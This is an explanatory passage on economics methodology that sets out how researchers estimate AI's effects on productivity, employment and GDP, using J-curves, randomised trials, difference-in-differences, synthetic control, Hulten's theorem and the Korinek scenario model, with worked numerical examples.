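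Industry data provide some evidence that AI has contributed to growth. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software companies, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But even a large gain in one sector has a limited effect on the total. If a sector produces 5 percent of output, a 6-point rise in its productivity growth adds only 0.3 points to the national rate. Some of the information sector's gain may also come from booming sales of AI services, which would raise output per hour even if the sector's own workers never used AI.

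### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also miss gains that have already begun. Firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their data to use a new technology well. This work is an investment because it raises future output, but statisticians record most of it as an ordinary cost. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the resulting pattern, in which measured productivity first dips and then climbs, the productivity J-curve.

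In the example below, total hours never change, and output would stay at 100 without AI. Workers spend 1 percent of their time on reorganisation in the first two years and none in the third. AI raises total output, including the value of the reorganisation, by 0.5 percent in the first year, and this gain grows to 2.5 percent by the third.

| Year | Total output | Unmeasured reorganisation | Measured output | True growth | Measured growth |
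|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 100.5 | 1 | 99.5 | 0.5% | −0.5% |
| 2 | 101.5 | 1 | 100.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 102.5 | 0 | 102.5 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

In the first year, a researcher using official data would conclude that AI had made the economy smaller. In the second year, firms are still reorganising, but the amount of unmeasured work has stopped rising, so measured growth matches true growth. In the third year, staff return to producing things that statisticians count, and measured growth is twice the true rate. A forecaster will therefore expect too little from AI if they extrapolate from the first year and too much if they extrapolate from the third.

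Heavy investment in AI may now be running ahead of measurable productivity gains. A Federal Reserve (2026) note describes this pattern as characteristic of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, spread through most of the economy. Fortune (2026) reports on a San Francisco Fed brief that compares today's AI spending with the early years of the internet, before the productivity boom of the late 1990s. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) argues that faster work on individual tasks does not automatically make a firm more productive and that complementary investments matter enormously.

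The J-curve cannot show that hidden gains exist, because measured productivity would also be disappointing if AI had achieved little. The size of any hidden gain depends on how much firms are reorganising. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI adoption was already widespread but shallow. The executives also perceived larger gains than their firms' measured results showed, which could mean that the measurements miss something or that the executives are too optimistic. If most firms have barely changed how they work, their unmeasured investment is probably small, and any hidden gain is probably small too.

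### Checking a claim about growth without AI

James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2 percent of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Someone could easily restate this as "without AI, growth would have been half as fast". Several checks show how much the restatement adds to what he calculated:

- See which spending the figure covers. Knightley's broad measure includes all software and information-processing equipment, whether or not it has anything to do with AI. With only computers, peripherals and software, the share falls to 44 percent.
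- Find out whether the author subtracted imports. Neither of these two shares does so. In Tedeschi's figures for the first quarter, subtracting imports removed about three quarters of the contribution.
- Convert the share into percentage points and look at the period. A large share may only mean that the rest of the economy had a bad few months.
- Make sure the figures are adjusted for inflation. Chip prices have surged, so part of the rise in dollar spending buys no additional equipment.
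- Ask what the workers and money would have done otherwise, and whether interest rates could change. If the author held everything else fixed, the claim describes the composition of growth and says little about growth without AI.
- Look for the effects of stock-market wealth and productivity. Investment figures include neither, so they can also understate AI's effect.
- Identify the world without AI. Removing spending above an old trend, as Furman did, leaves in place the AI that companies were already building before the boom.

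## Comparing workers, firms and places with less AI

Some workers, firms and countries use AI much less than others. A researcher can use such a group to estimate how heavier users would have fared without AI, provided that the two groups would have fared alike if neither had it. Research designs differ mainly in how they justify that assumption.

### Randomised trials

Comparisons are most credible when a lottery decides who may use AI, because the two groups should then be otherwise alike on average. The non-profit METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, ran trials of this kind with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a lottery decided for each task whether they could use AI. The comparison group was therefore the same developers' tasks on which they couldn't use AI.

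In the first trial, between February and June 2025, sixteen developers took 19 percent longer on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown.

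METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI are missing from the data. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers who answered its survey said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

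Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two, for a total saving of 20 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent instead of 20.

Deciding by lottery which submitted tasks can use AI still gives a fair comparison, as long as developers finish the tasks. But some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned no AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the hardest of these, the finished tasks without AI are easier than those with it, and AI looks less useful than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to count the hours they spent on a task.

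METR is considering several remedies. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the trial would no longer cover their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make them less selective about which tasks they submit, though even more people might refuse to take part. All these trials measure time or output on particular tasks, so estimating national productivity from them would take several more steps.

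### Difference-in-differences

AI doesn't affect occupations at random, so most studies of employment compare changes over time. Suppose AI can do much of a bookkeeper's work and none of an electrician's. Before AI, a town has 1,000 bookkeepers and 500 electricians. Three years later, it has 950 bookkeepers and 520 electricians.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
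| Electricians | 500 | 520 | +4% |
| Difference | | | −9 points |

Subtracting the electricians' change from the bookkeepers' change gives the difference-in-differences estimate of −9 percentage points. If the number of bookkeepers had grown by 4 percent, as the number of electricians did, the town would have 1,040 bookkeepers. It has 90 fewer, a shortfall of 8.7 percent.

The two groups can differ in size, pay or education, as long as they would have changed at the same rate without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't test it directly because they can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. If bookkeeping had already been falling 2 points behind every three years, AI would explain 7 of the 9 points.

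### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known application to AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

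The first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, and a later one reported 16 percent. Those estimates were adjusted for events at individual firms, but the 19 percent figure is not. On the current measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has since widened by 4 points, not the 6 points between the first version's 13 percent and the current 19 percent.

The comparison group is young workers in less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no comparable gap among older workers in the exposed occupations. This counts against explanations such as higher interest rates, which should have hurt both age groups. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, do tasks for them, rather than those where they use it to help with their own work. But the comparison would still be invalid if anything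 apart from AI made beginners less attractive to employers in office jobs.

Before ChatGPT, employment of young workers did not follow parallel trends in the jobs most and least exposed to AI. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, it rose by about 13 points in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed, and this relative measure has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom, but the remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

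Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 to 9 points. The smaller number is the better estimate if the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, an estimate whose confidence interval includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. It describes its results as early indicators and does not claim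 to have measured what AI caused.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work could have made beginners less attractive to employers, because beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly away from colleagues. It also spread in many of the same occupations as AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, rank occupations by exposure to each and find a correlation of 0.77. A study that considers only AI may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

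One study uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Across occupations within states, each standard deviation of extra AI exposure is associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. The fall shrinks to 0.41 points when the study controls for remote work. The estimate for remote work changes much less when the study controls for AI exposure, from 1.69 to 1.42 points.

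Separating the effects of AI and remote work requires jobs that rate high on one but not the other. Family therapists can work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, whereas bank tellers and receptionists have high exposure but have to be on site. The comparison fails if such jobs differ in other ways that affect the hiring of beginners. It could also fail if the AI exposure ratings are much less accurate than the remote-work ratings, though Lambert and Schindler find in simulations that random errors would rarely produce their result.

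When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to the payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrank only from 18 to 15 points. They found that exposed young workers fell behind even in jobs that nobody can do from home. They think their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and advertisements instead of payrolls. The economist Joshua Mask studied new workers' pay and found lower earnings in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from AI exposure (described in Temple University, 2026).

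The timing is also disputed. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, while Lambert and Schindler date the sharp break to late 2022. The newsletter also suggests that remote work made routine office tasks easier for machines to take over. If so, the effects of remote work and AI cannot simply be added together.

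An estimate of the economy without AI should still include remote work, because the pandemic would have spread it anyway. The estimate should therefore include the part of the hiring decline that remote work caused by itself, but exclude any extra decline that occurred because remote work made jobs easier to automate.

### Danish workers who use AI and those who do not

Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their AI use in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and eleven exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development.

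Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than otherwise similar workers who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to. This gap existed before ChatGPT's release, so a simple comparison of the two groups would wrongly attribute it to AI. After subtracting it, Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings or hours two years after the release, and they rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

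An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at 3 percent. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, the researchers would probably have detected it. The comparison between workers would be invalid if users' pay would have grown faster or slower than other workers' anyway. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, and the researchers adjust for this.

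Employment of young Danes in occupations exposed to AI has fallen, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at those that do not. This is evidence against the view that firms are replacing beginners with chatbots. However, firms could still have cut hiring because they expected to use AI later, which would cause the same fall at workplaces that do not encourage chatbots.

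Workers at the comparison workplaces also used AI. About 40 percent had used a chatbot on the job even where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, and employers that promoted AI use nearly doubled that share. If AI's effect is proportional to its use, comparing the two kinds of workplace captures only about half of the effect at those that promoted it. The records also end in December 2024, before much of the growth in AI agents and in the American employment gap.

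### When people lose access

A government ban on an AI service can create a natural experiment. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and the service returned about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares over 8,000 professional users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

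A loss that large and short looks more like disruption than the normal value of a chatbot. Programmers may have spent those days finding ways around the ban, in which case the recovery does not show that they could do without ChatGPT. The comparison would also be invalid if something else changed in only some of the countries. Good Friday, for instance, fell a week after the ban and is a holiday in Germany and Spain but not in Italy, so a comparison with those countries would exaggerate the Italian recovery unless researchers allowed for the holiday.

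Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied a larger sample of over 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* and found that the ban's effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks, so averaging the two groups would hide much of the effect.

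*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies with each other during Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT. Share prices of companies more exposed to AI did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed companies. Losing ChatGPT for a month cannot explain the whole gap, because losing even a full month's profit would lower the value of a company worth 15 years of profits by only 0.6 percent. Investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter rules, or other news may have affected the more exposed companies.

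Economists do not appear to have studied a comparable national ban from 2025 or 2026. A new ban would probably cause greater losses, because more people now organise their work around AI. But those losses would not measure what AI had added. People who have stopped practising a skill will do worse without AI than if it had never arrived, because they would have kept practising. The same is true of the developers in METR's trials.

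### Synthetic control

When no single country resembles the one under study, researchers can compare it with a weighted average of several others. In this method, called synthetic control, they choose the weights so that the average matches the studied country's history before the event. Kreitmeir and Raschky used it to study Google searches and the use of Tor, software that can help people get around internet blocks.

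Suppose that 60 percent of France's figure plus 40 percent of Portugal's matched Italy's for years before a ban in Italy. Afterwards France is at 105 and Portugal at 100, so the synthetic Italy, which is this weighted average, is at 103. If the real Italy is at 98, the estimated effect of the ban is −5. The method assumes that the same weights would have kept matching Italy's figure without the ban, and that the ban did not affect France or Portugal.

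This works for a ban because only one country loses AI. To estimate what AI has added to American GDP, a researcher would need countries without it, but rich countries adopted it at about the same time. Danish workers, for example, use AI about as much as Americans do. If AI has raised GDP by 4 percent in the United States and by 3 percent in the comparison countries, a synthetic control shows an effect of about 1 percent. If the comparison countries had gained more than the United States, AI would appear to have harmed the American economy.

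Using only countries where few people have AI does not solve the problem. Those countries are mostly poor, so no weighted average of them is likely to match American history. AI also affects them through the price of computer chips and demand for their exports.

### The missing intercept

Even a perfect comparison between groups leaves out whatever AI does to both of them. Suppose that its effect on employment in each group has two parts:

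effect on a group = common effect + (relative effect × the group's exposure)

Subtracting one group's outcomes from another's removes any effect common to both. Economists call this common effect the missing intercept, because the intercept of an equation is the part that does not depend on exposure. For example, the data-centre boom in Furman's simulation raises demand and interest rates, which affect workers whether or not they use AI, so a comparison between users and non-users mostly misses these effects.

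In the table, an economy would have had 100 million jobs without AI, half of them in exposed occupations. AI reduces exposed employment by 10 percent relative to other employment, so there are 90 exposed jobs for every 100 others.

| What happens in other occupations | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Total | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment does not change | 45.0m | 50.0m | 95.0m | −5.0% |
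| They hire everyone who loses an exposed job | 47.4m | 52.6m | 100.0m | none |
| Cheaper services and higher incomes create new jobs | 50.0m | 55.6m | 105.6m | +5.6% |

Comparing the two groups gives the same 10 percent fall in every row. In the middle row, each worker who moves between the groups widens the gap twice, by leaving one and joining the other. In the last row, AI causes no net loss of exposed jobs, and the gap comes entirely from growth in other employment. The extra workers must come from outside both groups, such as from unemployment or immigration.

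The payroll data on young Americans support a similar range of estimates. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and total employment at that age has since fallen by about 2 percent. The loss from AI is 2 percent if employment would otherwise have stayed flat, and about 11 percent if it would have grown by 10 percent, as it did in the less exposed jobs. Both estimates are consistent with the 19 percent gap between the more and less exposed jobs.

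Humlum and Vestergaard tried to measure the common effect in Denmark. The eleven occupations they studied have kept a steady share of about 20 percent of all hours and earnings, and almost no non-users report that AI has changed their pay. They also argue from a model that AI users affect other workers only if the users' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. This is good evidence against large spillovers within the labour market up to 2024, but it does not cover effects that start elsewhere, such as data centres raising interest rates.

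Christian Wolf's *The Missing Intercept* (2023) shows how to recover the common effect in a simpler case, a tax rebate that leads some households to spend more. Wolf takes the difference between households and adds the economy-wide effect of a similar rise in government spending, estimated from past data. AI also changes how much firms can produce, and the effects of government spending are a poor guide to that. Researchers therefore have to take AI's common effect from a model of the whole economy to turn differences between workers or firms into a national total.

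## Adding up gains task by task

Most economists who estimate what AI will add to output calculate the gain directly, rather than projecting the economy with and without AI and subtracting one from the other. Trials such as METR's measure how much time AI saves on particular tasks. Economists multiply each saving by the share of the economy's costs that goes to similar work, then add up the results to estimate the gain for the whole economy.

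### Hulten's theorem and the working formula

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate productivity by the percentage saved times the activity's share of the economy. If firms spend 2 percent of GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

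The theorem lets economists estimate the gain without working out where the freed bookkeepers go. In competitive markets, employers pay workers what they add to output, so a bookkeeper who moves to another job at the same pay adds about as much there. Firms will also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price, but the extra purchases are worth only slightly more to them than they cost. Economists can therefore ignore both adjustments when the saving is small, unless most businesses use too few inputs, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg found in nineteenth-century manufacturing.

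Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. He argues that as long as AI works by making tasks cheaper, its effect on productivity depends on what fraction of tasks it affects and how much it saves on each. In practice the calculation has four inputs:

TFP gain = labour share × share of tasks affected × share of those done with AI × gain on each

The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves workers' time, not rent or machinery. The third input accounts for tasks that AI could do but firms still give to people, perhaps because AI would cost more. Multiplying the second and third inputs gives the share of all work that people do with AI or hand over to it.

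### The same formula with different inputs

In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used this formula and got a result ten times as large as Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
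| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's result here is slightly below the 0.71 percent in Cunningham's compendium. The labour share seems to explain the difference, since using a share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent gives exactly 0.71 percent.

The next table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's. The middle column changes each input on its own, and the last column keeps each change and adds the next.

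| Input replaced | TFP gain, this change alone | TFP gain, changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Share of tasks affected | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Share done with AI | 1.44% | 4.33% |
| Cost saving | 0.98% | 6.42% |
| Labour share | 0.71% | 6.84% |

No single change takes the estimate above 2 percent. Together, the changes take it much higher because the inputs multiply, so a forecaster who is moderately optimistic about each input ends up very optimistic overall. For the same reason, the number of percentage points each change adds depends on the order in which the changes are made. Raising the share of tasks affected adds 1.3 points if it comes first and 4.6 points if it comes last.

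The trials are evidence about the cost saving, which accounts for a fairly small part of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement is about how much work people will do with AI. Acemoglu puts it at 4.6 percent of all work, while Aghion and Bunel put it at 30 percent. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people use it for 10 percent of the work on those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. AI use would have to grow a little more than threefold to reach Acemoglu's figure and about twentyfold to reach Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's figure looks low for the mid-2030s if adoption continues at anything like its recent pace, but we can't infer from the pace of adoption whether the newly affected tasks will gain as much as the first ones.

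Forecasters can also use the wrong units for the last input. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a gain of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, which gives about 20 percent over ten years. That is thirty times Acemoglu's result, although both assume the same share of tasks is affected. But 175.1 percent is a rise in output per hour, while Acemoglu uses the cost saving. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the cost of each unit by 64 percent, and using that figure lowers the result to 7 percent. The calculation also assumes that people use AI for every task it affects. Using Acemoglu's assumption of 23 percent of those tasks lowers the result further, to 1.7 percent.

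### Bottlenecks between sectors

The simple formula gives the same answer whether AI helps every industry a little or one industry a lot. But a large gain in one industry is worth less if people also need what other industries produce. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in offices and half in care, and households always buy equal amounts of the two services. When AI makes office workers more productive, some of them have to move into care to keep the amounts equal.

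| Output per office worker | Total output | Office work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 160 | 20% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0% |

The first doubling raises total output by 33 percent and the second by only 20 percent, because office work has become a smaller share of spending. A researcher who kept the original weight of one half would predict a 41 percent gain each time. However good AI becomes at office work, care limits total output to twice its original level.

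Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD allow for such bottlenecks. According to Conversable Economist, their latest estimates combine the gain per task, the exposure of each sector's tasks to AI, and a forecast of how many firms in each sector will adopt it. If adoption is slow, they estimate that AI will add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. If AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and its capabilities expand, it adds up to 1.3 points. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the slow case would be noticeable.

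In the OECD's 2024 estimates, the effect on TFP was about two thirds of the effect on labour productivity. If the same ratio holds, the new range is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which covers nearly all of the gap between Acemoglu's 0.07 and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. A single research team can therefore produce most of that gap by changing its assumptions about how quickly AI spreads and improves.

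### A model in which capital and workers adjust

The formula gives a gain in TFP, but GDP also depends on how much firms invest and how many people have jobs. Korinek and colleagues add both to the task-by-task calculation in a model of the American economy up to the start of 2030.

#### The path without AI

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year, as in the earlier growth-accounting example. New ideas contribute 1.67 points of that growth and the labour force contributes 0.33. GDP rises from 100 in 2024 to 112.7 in 2030, while the return to capital and the division of income between labour and capital stay constant.

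This steady growth requires research input to rise by 4.8 percent a year, because ideas get harder to find. That is much faster than GDP grows, so research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030.

#### From 3 percent of TFP to 8 percent of GDP

In the middle of their three scenarios, which they call "substantial change", AI affects 30 percent of tasks by 2030 and people use it for 40 percent of the work on them. It lowers the cost of that work by 0.45 in natural logarithms, which is a cost saving of 36 percent or a rise in productivity of 57 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives:

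0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is therefore about 3 percent higher than without AI. The exact figure is slightly lower, at 2.9 percent, because the tasks that AI makes cheaper come to take up a smaller share of total spending, as office work did in the earlier example.

GDP rises by 8.3 percent, mostly because firms build more capital. The capital stock in 2030 is 13.8 percent larger than without AI, and capital's share of income averages about 42 percent across the two paths. By the growth-accounting identity, the extra capital adds more than 5 percent to GDP, on top of the 3 percent from TFP. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent.

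Part of this investment would follow any improvement in productivity. If AI only helped workers and capital became available at an unchanged return, the 0.032 would become a GDP gain of 0.032 ÷ 0.6, or about 5.4 percent. The rest of the investment comes from automation. In this scenario, AI does three quarters of its work outright instead of helping a person do it. Each automated task needs computers in place of a worker, who can then produce something else.

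How much capital the economy can add is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. The GDP gain is 6.4 percent if the capital stock grows by only 1 percent, and 10.0 percent if investors supply any amount of capital at the old return. Average wages vary even more, from 1.6 percent below the path without AI in the first case to 5.6 percent above it in the second, because owners of capital keep more of the gain when capital is scarce.

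Even the middle assumption requires a huge investment boom. In the model, the capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 times GDP, so making it 13.8 percent larger costs nearly half a year's GDP. At today's rate of spending on data centres and their equipment, which Furman puts at 2.5 percent of GDP a year, that would take almost twenty years, even if none of the equipment wore out. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that world markets finance computing equipment and that firms can build it in a year or two. But 8.3 percent looks high for these inputs, and a forecaster who doubts the investment will happen should put the gain closer to the 3 percent from TFP.

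#### The three scenarios

All the scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and differ in what happens next. The gain per task starts at 0.30 to 0.45, in line with trials and evidence from leading firms. The "new tasks" row gives how many new tasks for people appear for each task AI automates.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs in 2030** | | | | |
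| Share of tasks affected | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain on each, in logs | – | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's work done outright | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
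| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Its gain of 0.30 in logs is a cost saving of 26 percent, almost the same as his 27 percent, and the resulting TFP gain is 0.7 percent, but it arrives by 2030 instead of over ten years. MIT Stone Center converts the three TFP gains to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year over six years. Most of the gains come late in that period, since the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the final year alone, well above the 3 to 5 percent at which Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal would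 call AI transformative, but GDP growth is only about half of Davidson's 30 percent threshold. In the substantial scenario, TFP growth reaches 2.3 percent and falls short of both thresholds.

The average wage hides a difference between two groups of workers. AI affects only what Korinek and colleagues call cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. In the extreme scenario, wages in these jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI and employment in them falls by 21.5 percent from mid-2026, while wages in all other jobs are 33.6 percent higher than without AI. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the increase in GDP.

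The TFP formula gives the same result whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, so it cannot show how AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines. When AI takes over a task completely, the whole wage for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the cost saving is tiny. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's AI progress with the extreme scenario's rate of automation, and assumed no new tasks and scarce capital. In that case, GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

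They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. To see which one the public expects, they surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs and ran it separately for each of the 3,259 who answered every question. The median GDP gain in 2030 was 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves.

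The answers also depended on how the survey asked about AI's abilities. Based on their answers about eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of such work by 2030. When the survey asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using the second figure in the formula instead of the first cuts the TFP gain by more than half.

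### Where the method breaks down

#### Large gains

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. In the extreme scenario, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 0.144 in logs, compared with 0.126 in the full solution. That error is small compared with a tenfold disagreement about inputs, but it grows with the gain. If AI did the same 30 percent of labour's tasks for free, TFP in the model would rise by about 49 percent. The simple formula would give an infinite rise using gains in logs, but only 18 percent using cost savings (0.6 × 0.30 × 100 percent). The two versions give nearly the same result for small savings, so a wide difference between them is a sign that the formula no longer applies.

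#### New ways to divide up work

The formula starts from a fixed list of tasks. But in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), firms choose what counts as a task, and they can let AI do several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. Suppose a report takes five steps of one hour each, and checking AI's work takes half an hour. If someone checks every step, AI saves two and a half hours, or 50 percent. If a single half-hour check of the finished report is enough, AI saves four and a half hours, or 90 percent. A trial of any single step would show only the 50 percent saving.

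New tasks are harder to include because no one knows what they will be worth. Korinek and colleagues add them to the model, but each new task costs as much as the work people already do, so it employs workers without making the economy more productive. New tasks even lower the GDP gain slightly because they reduce the demand for capital. In reality, people may create new kinds of work because it is more valuable than what they did before.

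#### New goods and further inventions

A product that does not exist yet has no share of spending, so its weight in the sum is zero. A new drug would count only through the savings on whatever treatment it replaces, however many lives it saved.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, and productivity growth returned to normal once every workplace had one. A task-by-task sum suits this kind of invention well. The electric dynamo at first saved energy by replacing the belts that drove factory machines. Then manufacturers realised that machines with their own motors could stand anywhere, and they redesigned their factories. A sum of the energy savings would have missed the gains from the new layouts. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for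 much longer.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They expect it to raise productivity but do not estimate by how much, and they note that firms have historically been slow to adopt revolutionary technologies.

Korinek and colleagues do include faster research, but it adds little by 2030. In their model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP on top of its existing trend, so in the extreme scenario it ends up about a third higher than without AI. If spending stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger. By 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger, because ideas take decades to accumulate. The model leaves out any effect of research on AI's own abilities, so they regard this result as a lower bound. Models that include this effect can produce much faster growth.

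### What the sum holds fixed

A task-by-task estimate doesn't require a forecast of growth without AI, so the choice between baselines of 1.7 and 2.0 percent hardly affects it. To forecast GDP, though, one has to add the estimated gain to a projection that excludes growth from AI. CBO's projection already includes about as much growth from AI as Acemoglu expects, so adding his estimate to it would count the gain roughly twice.

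The sum relies on assumptions about the comparison path, even though nobody estimates that path explicitly. It uses the mix of tasks from a base year (2024 for Korinek and colleagues). If an ageing population would have moved spending from office work to care anyway, the weights on AI's tasks are too high for later years. Korinek and colleagues also give both paths the same labour force and the same share of GDP for research. Their model leaves out extra demand from the AI boom, and any slump if many displaced workers cut their spending.

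Most importantly, the formula holds the cost of doing a task without AI at today's level, apart from general progress that benefits all work equally. Suppose that ordinary software would have made the affected tasks 10 percent cheaper over the next decade, and that AI replaces this software instead of building on it. A task that costs $100 today would then cost $73 with Acemoglu's saving of 27 percent, and $90 without AI. The true saving from AI is therefore 19 percent, which lowers his estimate of the TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.46 percent.

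## Models in which AI replaces most labour

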